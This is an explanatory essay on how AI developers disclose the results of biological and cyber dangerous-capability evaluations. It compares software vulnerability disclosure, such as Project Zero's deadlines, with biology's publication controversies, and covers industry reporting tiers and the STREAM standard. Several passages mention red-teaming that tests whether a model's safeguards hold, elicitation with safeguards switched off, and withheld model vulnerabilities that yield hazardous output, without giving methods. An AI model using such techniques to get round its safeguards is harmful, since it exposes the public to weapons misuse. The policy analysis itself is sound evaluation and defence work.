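# Disclosure norms for biological and cyber AI evaluations

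## What an AI capability evaluation discloses

AI developers and several government institutes test large AI models for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer system. These tests, called dangerous-capability evaluations, measure whether a model could help a person cause serious harm or could cause it on its own. Developers publish some of what they learn in a model report, which is released with a new model and which many developers call a system card. They also leave a lot out, and people disagree about how much they should withhold.

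Part of the disagreement arises because cybersecurity and biology, the fields the tests draw on, handle disclosure differently. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker first and the public once a fix exists. In biology, a fix may take years or never come, and researchers have sometimes withheld dangerous details with no date for releasing them. An AI evaluation can uncover both software flaws and dangerous biological details.

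*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It argues that public documentation gives governments and outside researchers the evidence to avoid both too much caution and too little. It cites Merck, which obscured worrying data about its drug Vioxx for five years, as a warning about safety evidence that only the seller can see. It also accepts that some details of a test could help a malicious user. Those details depend on the kind of test.

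### The main forms of evaluation

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts biological evaluations into benchmarks, red-team exercises and controlled studies of people. Cyber evaluators use similar methods but put more weight on tasks the model carries out itself.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that evaluators can give to different models, usually with automatic grading. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) describes a harmless example from biology. Specialists planted one error in each of 125 laboratory protocols, such as a changed incubation temperature, serious enough to ruin the experiment. The model gets the protocol and a description of the failed result, and has to name the error. It may give only one answer, because models otherwise tend to list several possible changes. Anyone can download the tasks. Laurent and colleagues wanted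 to know how useful models are to working biologists, but an evaluator worried about weapons would test much the same skill, since growing a pathogen also involves experiments that fail for obscure reasons.

In a red-team exercise, experts act as attackers, often to test whether a model's safeguards hold. They prompt the model and adjust their approach to its responses. Because there is no fixed list of questions, the results are hard to compare across models, but red-teamers can find problems that nobody thought to write a question about.

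Neither method shows whether a person with the model gets further than a person without it. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm beyond what conventional tools already allow. A human uplift study measures this directly by giving one group the model and another group only the older tools. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial in a physical laboratory. The 153 participants, who had little laboratory experience, were given eight weeks to work through tasks that together model the making of a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 participants with AI models and the internet completed the core sequence of tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with the internet alone (6.6%).

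That null result is imprecise. With nine completions in total, the 95% interval for the ratio between the groups ran from 0.24 to 2.62, and the group with AI did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. The result also covers only models from mid-2025. Still, Hong and colleagues compare it with benchmarks on which models of that period outscored experts, and the gap is large enough that a reader should not treat a benchmark score as a measure of uplift.

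Agentic tasks put the model in a simulated environment with tools, typically a command line, and give it a goal that takes many steps to reach. The standard harmless example in cyber is the capture-the-flag exercise, which comes from security competitions. Evaluators set up an isolated computer running a small program with a deliberate flaw, such as a login page that mishandles a malformed password, and hide a line of text that the model can reach only by exploiting the flaw. The model passes if it returns the text. Because the evaluators planted the flaw, a pass reveals nothing about real software. If they instead use the current release of a real program, the same exercise can expose a flaw that its maker does not know about.

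An autonomy assessment uses similar environments to measure how far an AI agent can pursue long tasks, acquire resources or act without human direction. It doesn't have to involve biology or hacking, so neither field's conventions determine how to report it.

### The layers of a report

The most visible part of an evaluation is its headline result (a score, a success rate or a risk level). An evaluation can also disclose the method behind that result. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports both for a test built from laboratory protocols. OpenAI asked scientists with doctorates to write down protocols they had used themselves, introduce realistic mistakes and describe the failures that followed. The resulting test had 52 protocols with three questions each. Twelve independent experts took it, and every model scored below 36.4%, the 80th percentile of the human scores.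 Readers need the method to see that this threshold is rough, since the top fifth of twelve people is only two or three individuals.

Small choices of method change scores a great deal, so a developer could truthfully report very different results for the same model on similar skills. Laurent and colleagues replaced their older benchmark with one that covered similar skills but used open answers instead of multiple choice and required the model to find material or read it from files. Accuracy fell by between 26% and 46%, depending on the model.

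Sample tasks let outsiders judge whether a test is hard and whether it is relevant to the threat. In biology, the tasks themselves may be sensitive. OpenAI built its questions on non-public protocols, partly so that a model could not rely on well-known published procedures. For other tests, the concern is misuse. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* says that a benchmark of roughly 1,000 bacterial biothreat prompts is awaiting a hazard review before publication. Redaction partly solves this problem. McCaslin and colleagues black out the pathogen, the trait and the protocol steps in an invented question about modifying a pathogen, and readers can still tell what level of expertise it demands.

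Another item to disclose is elicitation, the effort evaluators make to draw out the model's best performance. It includes the wording of prompts, the tools and number of attempts the model gets, any extra training, and whether the evaluators switched off the safeguards. A low score is hard to interpret without these details, because the model may lack the ability or the testers may not have tried hard enough to draw it out. In another invented example from McCaslin and colleagues, the same model averages 47.3% under standard conditions and 63.7% with additional software support, a larger resource limit and the best of five attempts. But a full account of how evaluators got the best performance out of a model on weapons questions also shows others how to do the same. Where developers withhold such details, McCaslin and colleagues ask for a third-party attestation, a public statement by an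 independent body that has seen them.

Transcripts, the full record of what a model wrote and did, are the richest layer short of the findings themselves, and they help explain scores. Hong and colleagues read their participants' transcripts and found that the models often produced wrong DNA sequences and reagents for the cloning task, which a completion rate would not reveal. The same detail makes transcripts the hardest layer to clean, because a transcript of a successful run on a dangerous task contains the steps that worked.

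The last layer consists of specific findings, which are flaws or harmful facts discovered during the evaluation. Much of the dispute about disclosure depends on distinguishing these findings from the earlier layers.

### Capability results and specific findings

A capability result describes what a model can do, such as what share of the tasks it solves or whether it helps novices finish a laboratory sequence. A specific finding identifies a flaw in a particular version of a program, or the effect of a particular change to a virus. A model report could state that a model discovers unknown flaws in widely used software without naming any of them.

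Proving that a model can find unknown flaws without revealing them is harder in practice than in theory, because the best proof is a list of the flaws. A hash commitment partly solves this problem. The developer publishes a short code computed from the secret text, then releases the text once a fix is available. Anyone can then check that the text existed, unchanged, when the code was published.

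Software security developed its disclosure procedures for specific findings. CERT/CC has long relayed reports between people who find flaws and the companies that must fix them. Its *What is Vulnerability Coordination?* describes a vulnerability as a flaw in a software or hardware component that lets an attacker do what the system would normally forbid. Under full disclosure, the finder immediately publishes everything, including working attack code, whether or not a fix exists. Supporters say this informs users and puts pressure on the maker. Under coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maker first, and the two negotiate a date and publish together, usually after a fix or at a deadline. The fix is normally a patch, which is a change to the software that removes the flaw. By extension, the word covers any specific fix that someone can distribute. A patch protects only those who install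 it, and the time between its release and its installation is called the patch gap.

CERT/CC favours coordination, but its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* acknowledges that the security community has never agreed on how to disclose vulnerabilities. It says the disagreement is over when to publish, how much detail to include and who the audience should be. AI evaluations raise the same three questions, but there is not obviously a vendor who can patch the problem.

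*Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) proposes a detailed version of the procedure for capability results. Whoever discovers that a model has a dangerous ability would report it to a central coordinator, preferably inside the US government. The coordinator would pass the report to "defenders" before the public heard of it. In its hypothetical cyber case, a developer notices partway through training that a model has become much better at finding and exploiting flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer tells the coordinator, the coordinator tells the federal cybersecurity agency, and the government and developer use the model to look for weaknesses before an attacker can.

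The proposal is right that defenders can act on a warning. The responses it lists include hardening the electricity grid, restricting access to the model, and synthesis screening, in which DNA makers check their orders for dangerous sequences. Most of these make the capability harder to use rather than removing it the way a patch removes a software flaw. The proposal also depends on malicious actors either not yet knowing of the capability or being unable to get a model that has it, and a wide release of the model can end both conditions. Deciding when to report is also difficult. A finder can usually demonstrate a software flaw by exploiting it, but many of the 66 experts interviewed for the proposal volunteered that existing definitions of dangerous capabilities are too vague. Whether coordinated disclosure would work for capability results is therefore an open question, and the answer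 may differ between a model that finds bugs, which defenders can also use, and one that helps with pathogens.

### When true information is the hazard

Arguments for withholding mostly rest on the philosophical concept of an information hazard. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defines this as a risk that arises from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is a clear example. A general idea can also be hazardous, and sometimes so can merely showing that something is possible.

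A subtler risk is an attention hazard, which arises when a publication points harmful actors to an idea or tool they had overlooked, even if the information was already public. Bostrom reasons that an adversary must search among a vast number of possible ways to do harm, and that anyone who singles out the potent ones shortens the search. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of al-Qaeda, which began a bioterror programme after Americans had voiced their fear of one. A capability result can be an attention hazard even if it contains no instructions for causing harm. For example, a developer that announces its model outscores virologists tells would-be attackers which model to try.

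Secrecy can also backfire. Bostrom notes that a clumsy attempt to suppress an idea advertises its value, and Lewis and colleagues add that secrecy keeps well-meaning people from preparing. How much secrecy achieves depends on rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same flaw or fact. Lewis and colleagues argue that if the likely attackers are few and highly skilled, easily found information can circulate, since they probably have it or soon will. If the attackers are numerous and unskilled, publishing even an easy insight may help them overcome an obstacle they would not have overcome alone. On that reasoning, the right amount of disclosure depends on the likely attackers as well as the information.

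The usual compromise is tiered disclosure, which means publishing some information, sharing more with vetted people and keeping the rest private. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on reporting tiers recommends this for biological evaluations. Tiered disclosure leaves open which information belongs in which tier, and whether the answer should be the same for cyber evaluations.

Opinions differ on what the disclosure norms should be. One position is that biology and cybersecurity need separate norms, because software flaws can usually be patched but there is often no fix for a dangerous biological fact. Another is that developers should report biological evaluations more openly, because outsiders cannot check a safety claim based on a secret test. The third is that cyber disclosure practice has to change, because AI models that find and exploit flaws quickly disrupt the timing that coordinated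 disclosure relies on.

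## How software security and biology came to treat dangerous findings differently

Nobody designed either field's disclosure rules in advance. In software security, they developed over some thirty years of disputes between the people who find flaws and the companies that have to fix them. Biologists published nearly everything and improvised when a particular paper alarmed someone. Governments and brokers keep many software flaws secret, and most of the biology papers that caused the greatest alarm appeared in full, so it would be wrong to call software security open and biology secretive.

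### From vendor silence to full disclosure

At the start of the 1990s, someone who found a flaw in a program could do little except report it privately to the vendor, meaning the company or open-source project that maintains the software, or to CERT/CC. CERT/CC began work at Carnegie Mellon University in 1988, after the Morris worm, a self-copying program, disrupted much of the early internet. It generally kept a report private until the vendor had a fix, and vendors were often slow. Delay does a vendor little harm, because its customers suffer the break-ins and usually can't tell which flaw let the intruder in.

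Bugtraq, a public mailing list that opened in 1993, gave people who found software flaws another way to report them. Its subscribers practised full disclosure, which meant publishing the details of a flaw. System administrators could protect themselves at once, for instance by switching off the faulty feature, but attackers could read the list too.

That drawback became hard to ignore in 2001, when the Code Red and Nimda worms spread across hundreds of thousands of machines. Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, blamed researchers who published attack code and called the practice "information anarchy". His complaint was only partly fair, because Microsoft had already released patches for the main flaws the worms exploited, and much of the blame lay with slow installation.

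### Why the deadline exists

CERT/CC had by then adopted a compromise. From October 2000 it gave vendors 45 days and then published the flaw, whether or not a patch existed. Many vendors preferred coordinated disclosure with no deadline, in which the finder waits until the vendor is ready. Google's researchers worked that way for over a decade. Project Zero (2019), the Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, describes the results as unimpressive. Many fixes took more than six months, and vendors never fixed some of the flaws.

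Project Zero has growing evidence of rediscovery, in which attackers find or buy many of the same flaws that researchers report. It therefore rejects the assumption that only the finder and the vendor know about a flaw, in which case a slow fix would do no harm. The team can't say how often rediscovery happens for any particular flaw, but if it happens regularly, users are in danger until the flaw is fixed. A vendor has little reason to shorten that wait unless the flaw will be published on a fixed date.

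Project Zero started in 2014 with a fixed 90-day limit, after which it published the technical details of a flaw even if the vendor had not released a patch. The rule caused controversy within months, when Project Zero published flaws in Windows 8.1 and OS X that Microsoft and Apple had not yet patched. According to Middlebury's *Google Updates Disclosure Policy after Windows OS X Zero Day Controversy* (2015), Google answered that deadlines had long been standard practice in the industry and pointed to CERT/CC, Yahoo and the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and reports them to vendors. The length of the deadline was less standard, with SecurityWeek's *Google Updates Controversial Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* giving the Zero Day Initiative's limit as 120 days, and there is no evidence in this history that 90 days is the correct limit.

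Some of the friction was over timing. One vendor had scheduled its monthly update for two days after a disclosure deadline expired. In February 2015 Google therefore added a 14-day grace period for vendors that commit to releasing a fix within that time.

The deadline seems to work. Google (2015) counted 154 flaws that vendors had fixed after Project Zero reported them, 85% of them within 90 days. Among flaws both reported and fixed since October 2014, the share was 95%. Those figures slightly overstate the policy's success, since they leave out flaws that were still open. Willis (2020), who works at Project Zero, reported that vendors met the deadline for 97.7% of the team's reports.

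Project Zero's later figures cover 1,927 flaws that it handled between February 2015 and July 2025 under the 90-day rule with the grace period available. Vendors fixed 1,629 of them within 90 days and another 238 in the following fortnight, and the team published the other 60 without a patch. So vendors fixed four-fifths of the 298 late cases within two weeks of the deadline, which is hard to explain unless they were working towards it. These are still one team's figures about its own policy, with no comparison group, and Project Zero acknowledges that some vendors put its reports ahead of others that carried no deadline. Some of the gain may therefore have come from vendors delaying fixes for flaws that other people reported.

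Sixty flaws were published unfixed, but Project Zero argues that publishing a few such flaws barely helps attackers. Its reports usually describe one link in the chain of flaws an attacker would need, and anyone skilled enough to complete the chain could probably have built another without help. The fix also tends to arrive soon after the missed deadline. This argument is based on the judgement of experienced people rather than on measurement, and it depends on attack skill being scarce.

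The team has also made exceptions to the rule when a fix was unusually hard. It counts ten extensions among about 2,100 cases. The longest, at 216 days, was for Spectre and Meltdown, a group of flaws in the design of computer processors. So even in software security, a problem that nobody can fix quickly stays secret for longer.

### From 90 days to "90 + 30"

Project Zero spent the next several years trying to allow for the patch gap. It had usually published details soon after a fix came out, but in 2020 it tried waiting until day 90 regardless of when the vendor released the fix. If a vendor patched early, its users would have extra weeks to update, and the team hoped this would encourage vendors to patch faster.

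Willis (2021) writes that Project Zero saw no significant change in how fast vendors produced patches, and that vendors still worried about details coming out before most users had updated. From April 2021 the team therefore followed a rule it called "90 + 30". The vendor had 90 days to release a patch, and if it met that deadline, Project Zero published the details 30 days after the patch. In one example from Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. If the vendor missed the deadline and had no grace period, Project Zero published the details on day 90. For flaws that attackers were already exploiting, the vendor had seven days to release a patch.

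Willis admitted that the extra month had a drawback, because defenders had to wait for the technical details they use to judge how urgent a patch is, check that it works and look for similar flaws elsewhere. He expected to compensate by shortening both periods, perhaps to 84 and 28 days in 2022. That reduction never happened, and the rule lasted until November 2026, when Project Zero dropped the extra month and announced shorter deadlines. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, attributes the shorter deadlines to AI.

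Before that, in July 2025, Project Zero began a trial in which it would publicly name the vendor and product within about a week of reporting a flaw. It would also give the dates of the report and the deadline, but withhold all technical details. Willis explained that the trial was meant to address a delay the existing rule did not cover. A company that makes a chip driver may finish a fix months before the phone makers that use the driver pass it on to their customers. With early notice, those phone makers would know to expect a fix.

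Willis argued that the notices would not help attackers, because everyone already assumes that complex software contains flaws. Schneier (2025), in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, had mixed feelings about the change. Willis's argument seems right for a phone or an operating system, where an attacker learns almost nothing from news of one more flaw. It would not apply in a field where the existence of a danger is itself surprising.

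### The flaws that nobody reports

These rules bind only people who choose to report what they find. Intelligence agencies also look for flaws, and they keep some secret to use for spying. In the United States, officials use the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, whose charter the White House published in 2017, to decide whether to tell the vendor about a flaw or keep it secret. They weigh the flaw's value for intelligence work against the danger to American users if it stays unfixed.

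The best-known failure of this kind of secrecy came in the same year. The National Security Agency had for years kept secret an attack on Windows called EternalBlue, which left Windows users exposed. Microsoft released a patch in March 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published the attack in April, and in May the WannaCry worm used it to disable computers around the world, including many in British hospitals. Many organisations had still not installed the patch by then.

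Brokers also buy software flaws from researchers and sell them to governments, on the understanding that nobody tells the vendor. In 2019 one broker, Zerodium, publicly offered up to $2.5 million for a complete attack on an Android phone. Project Zero says it publishes its own attack research partly because the rewards for keeping such research private are growing.

Nobody knows how many software flaws people hold without disclosing them, but some surface when attackers use them. Google's threat analysts counted 75 previously unknown flaws that attackers exploited in 2024, according to CyberScoop's *Project Zero disclosure policy change puts vendors on early notice*. Coordinated disclosure is therefore the custom only among those in the field who want the flaws fixed.

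### Biology publishes by default

Academic biologists work under strong pressure to publish. As Lewis and colleagues point out, funders increasingly require researchers to make their data public, and withheld papers seldom help researchers get tenure. Governments have mostly supported open publication. A 1985 US directive left the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible" and reserved classification for exceptions, and Germany protects freedom of research in its constitution.

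Secrecy is customary only among people who work on biosecurity, a much smaller community, and only for a small class of findings. Biologists have occasionally limited their own research. In 1974 they called for a voluntary halt to some experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and the Asilomar conference that followed let the work resume under strict guidelines. The halt addressed the risk of something escaping from a laboratory. The idea that a paper could itself be dangerous became prominent later.

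Some evidence suggests the worry is realistic. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025), a working paper from RAND, a US research organisation, describes how al-Qaeda's deputy leader started an anthrax programme after reading Western scientific journals. The group set up a crude laboratory, but the reading did not get it a usable weapon, and it never carried out the mass release it wanted.

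### Four alarming findings

In 2001 a group of Australian researchers published a paper on mousepox, a virus of mice. While looking for a way to control mouse populations, they found that a version of the virus they had modified killed mice vaccinated against the ordinary form. Mousepox is related to smallpox, so readers immediately asked whether someone could defeat the smallpox vaccine in a similar way. The Australian government had judged that publishing was safer, largely because another group might otherwise make the same change to a contagious virus without realising what it would do.

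Critics said information about strengthening a relative of smallpox could only endanger people. Another group at the same institution said anyone could have predicted the result, and that the researchers should not have done the experiment. Others thought the paper had helped security, because it showed that a vaccine alone might not be enough and prompted work on drugs against smallpox. Lewis and colleagues report all these reactions, and later events did not settle which was right.

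The dispute over H5N1 bird flu involved far more people. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier, a Dutch virologist, told a conference that his laboratory had made the virus contagious between mammals. Yoshihiro Kawaoka, who works in Wisconsin and Tokyo, had reached a similar result by a different method. H5N1 rarely infects people, but by early 2018 it had killed 454 of the 860 people with confirmed infections. The true death rate is probably lower, since mild cases often go unconfirmed. Both groups had already submitted papers when the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, began reviewing the research.

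In December 2011 the board asked the authors and journals to publish the main conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. Lewis and colleagues summarise this advice, less precisely, as a recommendation not to publish. Officials hoped to give the missing details to scientists who needed them, but no system for that existed, and a World Health Organization meeting in February 2012 concluded that setting one up quickly would be too difficult. Meanwhile, the Dutch government treated Fouchier's paper as an export that needed a licence. In March the board reviewed revised versions and changed its mind, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May 2012 and *Science* published Fouchier's in June, both in full.

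Flu researchers had by then agreed to pause such experiments, and they resumed most of them in 2013 under new rules for vetting proposals. The argument about publication never reached a conclusion. Opponents thought the papers made it much easier to build a dangerous flu strain. Supporters thought health officials needed to know which changes to watch for in wild birds. The episode shows that tiered disclosure needs a system for deciding who should receive the details and delivering them. The board proposed tiered disclosure and many people agreed with it in principle, but it failed because no such system existed.

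In the next case, by contrast, the researchers chose to withhold information. In 2013 two papers described what seemed to be a new type of botulinum toxin, the poison that causes botulism. The authors asked the journal to publish the papers without the toxin's genetic sequence, and the journal agreed, explaining that no antitoxin yet existed against the new type. The authors' own tests had suggested that the existing antitoxins did not work.

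When other laboratories obtained the bacterium, they found that the researchers had been wrong. The toxin was a hybrid of known types, and an existing antitoxin neutralised it, so the stated reason for withholding the sequence no longer applies. Lewis and colleagues treat the case as a warning about secrecy, because withholding the sequence also limited the number of groups that could work on a treatment or check the original claim. Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues observe in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions* that a researcher can reverse a decision to withhold but can't take back a disclosure. Here the decision was reversed, and the sequence is now public. A temporary restriction would look much wiser if the toxin had been untreatable, and the researchers could not have known in 2013 whether it was. They could, however, have given the bacterium to other laboratories sooner.

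Horsepox, the last of the four, is another relative of smallpox. A Canadian team funded by Tonix, an American drug company that wanted a better smallpox vaccine, rebuilt the virus from mail-order DNA. The news came out in July 2017, and critics objected that the same approach might bring back smallpox, which vaccination had eradicated by 1980. Two journals rejected the paper. *PLOS ONE* published it in January 2018, after its committee on dual-use research (work that could also be used to cause harm) decided that the benefits outweighed the risks.

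No authority asked the team to hold back, and no rule would have required it to comply. The news came out six months before the paper, so by the time the journal's committee met, anyone interested already knew that such a reconstruction was possible. The committee could decide only whether to release the method. Lewis and colleagues mention horsepox as a sign that existing arrangements sometimes fail.

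### Deciding earlier, and for whom

Based on these cases, Lewis and colleagues recommend that researchers anticipate hazardous results before starting work, consider how much a result would help both well-meaning and malicious people, and disclose it in the way that puts malicious people at the greatest disadvantage.

Anticipating hazards comes first because attempts to keep a finding secret tend to fail when they start late. By the time a finished paper reaches a journal, its authors have often presented it at a conference. Researchers can't foresee every hazard, but Lewis and colleagues think some of the famous ones might have been foreseeable.

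They suggest judging how much a result helps an attacker by asking what it adds to information that is already easy to get. Many harmful projects need several pieces of knowledge, and the piece that is hardest to discover is the most dangerous. Information deserves particular care if it replaces something an attacker lacks, such as money or skilled staff, or if it will become easier to use as technology gets cheaper. When it is unclear how hazardous a result is, they lean towards caution, because underestimating a catastrophe does more harm than overestimating one.

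They then apply this to their own cases. Publishing the botulinum sequence could at worst have led to a new terror weapon, since even states have struggled to spread toxins widely, so the case for at least limited disclosure was fairly good. For mousepox, the worst outcome was a smallpox epidemic that vaccines could not stop, so the argument for publishing had to be much stronger. H5N1 is harder to judge because dangerous flu strains can also arise naturally. Publishing helps someone build one, but withholding makes it harder to spot a natural one.

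Lewis and colleagues want more options for disclosure between publishing everything and publishing nothing. A database could verify who is asking for a sequence. Authors could avoid pointing out how someone might misuse a result, or they could rely on jargon and on practical laboratory knowledge, which papers seldom record, to make misuse harder. Lewis and colleagues concede that this obscurity may not last as the literature becomes more accessible. A model that explains jargon to novices clearly threatens it, although the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that practical skill was still a barrier in 2025.

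It is often unclear who should carry out the recommendations. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* reports that many institutions have no systematic way to decide about disclosure. The US advisory board's original remit included help with difficult experiments, but it has not offered that help since the H5N1 controversy of 2012. RAND proposes forms that researchers complete before a project gets approval, early in the work and again at the end. Reviewers score the probability and impact of misuse on five-point scales, and the combined score determines whether the team can publish freely, should leave out methods or data, or should in rare cases stop. RAND tried the process on its own projects. The forms are a sensible way to act on the advice about anticipation, but nobody has yet shown that two institutions using them would reach the same decision.

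### US policy since July 2026

The American government has taken the idea of deciding early much further. For years its policies mostly used a list of dangerous organisms to decide which risky experiments needed extra review. The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, replaces the policies of 2012, 2014, 2017 and 2024 and bans federal funding for what it calls dangerous gain-of-function research. This means work that could seriously harm society and that either gives an organism or toxin certain more dangerous properties, such as spreading more easily or defeating a vaccine, or recreates an extinct one. The definition covers any biological agent. *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a statement by the director of the National Institutes of Health, presents this as the first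 explicit prohibition of such work.

Research that might produce one of these results can receive money only after an independent body has reviewed it and found that it falls outside the ban. Scientists have to assess their proposals in writing before they apply. If funded work unexpectedly falls into the banned category, they have to stop at once and tell the funder within 24 hours. A scientist or institution that breaks these rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

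The policy is much less strict about publication. It suggests that journals consider setting up review procedures, and that editors could scrutinize worrying manuscripts more closely than usual. Funding terms may also limit how a team shares its results, and institutions must avoid releasing information that compromises national security. But there is no general procedure or deadline for deciding whether a finished paper should be published. Authors, institutions and editors still make that decision for most papers, as they did in 2001.

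The ban would have affected the four cases unevenly. Wain-Hobson, a virologist who welcomes the policy, writes in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that it prohibits experiments like those of Fouchier and Kawaoka. The horsepox team worked in Canada on private money, so a ban on American federal funding would not have stopped it. Jones Day (2026), a law firm, notes that ending all such research in the United States, including privately funded work, would take further legislation. Nobody had engineered the botulinum toxin, which came from a patient, and a ban on making pathogens more dangerous does little about hazards that scientists find in nature.

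Purely computational research is also exempt from the ban unless it involves a foreign country, institution or person that the government has designated as a concern. An evaluation that only asks an AI model about pathogens would normally be exempt. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor work combining AI and biology, but the policy contains no instructions for AI developers about what to publish.

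How the rules will work in practice is uncertain. The policy gave funding agencies 120 days, until 17 November 2026, to issue guidance. Projects that the government suspended in 2025 stay suspended until the guidance and the review body are in place. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), a Chinese report on the American debate, puts their number at 40, about half of them connected with tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and responds to treatment. It quotes the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who has long wanted stricter oversight, as saying that the policy could prove too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, who co-wrote *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, told Huxiu's source that the policy aims to chill all research on infectious disease. Her objection shows that people can take information hazards seriously without favouring a ban on the research that produces them.

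### Waiting for a defence

In both fields, people who hold back a finding usually do so because no defence exists yet. Project Zero waits for a patch, and the journal that withheld the botulinum sequence was in effect waiting for an antitoxin. But software researchers publish some flaws before they are fixed so that vendors take disclosure deadlines seriously. The mousepox and H5N1 papers also came out before anyone had a new defence, partly because their supporters thought publication would help people develop one.

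Software security has a disclosure routine that biology lacks. A finder knows whom to tell, how long to wait and what happens if the vendor does nothing, and Project Zero's public tracker marks each case in which the deadline passed without a fix. The H5N1 authors waited months while officials on two continents worked out who was entitled to decide. The botulinum authors and their journal agreed to withhold a sequence without setting a date to reconsider, and no company or agency had a duty to produce the antitoxin they were waiting for. Biology's closest equivalent to the software routine is probably Microsoft's Paraphrase Project, though the weakness it found was in software used to screen DNA synthesis orders. Its researchers privately warned DNA suppliers and published after a fix had gone out.

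## What evaluation reports publish in each domain today

Most of the written guidance on publishing AI evaluations concerns biology. Cyber evaluators can use software security's disclosure procedures, but these cover specific findings rather than capability results.

### The industry's tiers for biology

The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, a brief from March 2025, sorts the contents of a biological evaluation by who should see them. It is based on discussions among experts at the Forum's member companies. Its approach is precautionary, so information goes to a wider audience only when there is high confidence that it will not create an information or attention hazard.

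| Tier | Who sees the information | What it includes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The public | Research question; field of biology; outline of the methods; background of human participants; models tested\*; example tasks\*; method of analysis\*; main findings\*; full methods and results for public benchmarks; limitations |
| 2 | Trusted networks, such as government agencies, vetted researchers and other developers | Full threat models (who might cause harm, and by what steps)\*; detailed methods; detailed analysis of the results\*; outline of how testers enhanced the model\* |
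| 3 | Those who need it in order to act, such as the developer or a security agency | Specific model vulnerabilities\*; training data; private test sets |

An asterisk marks information that may move to another tier depending on the results.

Under the public tier of this precautionary scheme, developers should report a model's accuracy, even on private tests, and how human participants did. They should also publish one example question from each benchmark, blacking out hazardous details such as the name of the virus.

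Many of the experts wanted developers to publish details of their elicitation, but too few agreed for those details to go in the public tier. The brief suggests that a developer might publish the number of hours it spent on elicitation, or mention in general terms that the model had tools, and share further details only with trusted contacts.

The items with asterisks depend on what the evaluation finds. For example, developers should normally name the models they tested, but not if this would direct an attacker to a model with a serious exploitable weakness. The brief isn't quite consistent on this point. One passage allows developers to name such a model if it is already public, so that outside security experts can help, but a later passage makes no such exception.

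Some experts also argued that a developer claiming its model lacks a dangerous capability should publish more than usual about every part of the evaluation. Such an evaluation contains less that an attacker could use, and outsiders need the details to check the claim. If a model has crossed a danger threshold, researchers might publish little more than the overall risk level. This makes sense for any single report, but the public then learns least about the models that most worry their developers. A developer that suddenly published less than usual would also give attentive readers a strong hint about what it had found.

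A Frontier Model Forum brief suggests that developers may share a specific model vulnerability more widely once they have fixed it, or after a preset time such as 12 months. This resembles a software disclosure deadline, though it is about four times as long as Project Zero's 90 days. It covers only weaknesses in the AI model, such as a method of getting it to produce hazardous information. The brief has no similar time limit for biological information, so a detailed threat model or a private set of weapons questions could stay secret indefinitely.

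### Cyber has shared thresholds but no tiers

These tiers seem to have no cyber counterpart. On 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum's *Publications* page listed several documents on cyber risk, but none was a brief on how to report cyber evaluations.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares the levels of cyber capability that member companies consider dangerous. Most companies ask whether a model could help someone with little expertise carry out a sophisticated attack, and whether it could carry out a whole attack without human help. Nearly all also treat a model's ability to find unknown flaws as a major warning sign. One of Meta's thresholds is whether a model can find and exploit critical flaws in popular, well-secured software before defenders can find and patch them.

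The best proof that a model has crossed one of these thresholds may be a list of unpatched flaws, which is a reporting problem the biology tiers were not designed for. Coordinated disclosure covers the flaws, but not how much to publish about the prompts, tools and attempts involved in finding them.

Developers can share sensitive results from either field through the Frontier Model Forum's private information-sharing channel. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* describes the channel as covering weaknesses in AI models, threats against them, and dangerous capabilities, including biological and cyber capabilities. So cyber has something like the middle tier, though there is no published scheme for deciding what belongs in it.

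### STREAM, a checklist for reports

The Forum's tiers cover who may see a detail, while STREAM, a reporting standard, covers which details a reader needs to judge a test. McCaslin and colleagues developed STREAM with 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. It applies only to benchmarks for chemical and biological risks.

The criteria fall into six groups:

- **Threat relevance.** The developer explains which danger the test is relevant to, gives an example question with an answer, and states what score would suggest that the model has or lacks the capability.
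- **Test construction and grading.** The report gives the number and type of questions and explains how people or software graded the answers.
- **Elicitation.** It identifies the exact model version, the safeguards in place during the test and the techniques that testers used to get good answers.
- **Model performance.** It gives average or best scores, their uncertainty, the number of runs and any results under other conditions.
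- **Baseline performance.** It describes how human experts did on the test and who they were, or explains why there is no human comparison and offers another.
- **Interpretation.** It gives an overall conclusion and the evidence that would have changed it. It also includes a forecast for the near future, the time staff had to study the results before release, and any notable disagreement about them.

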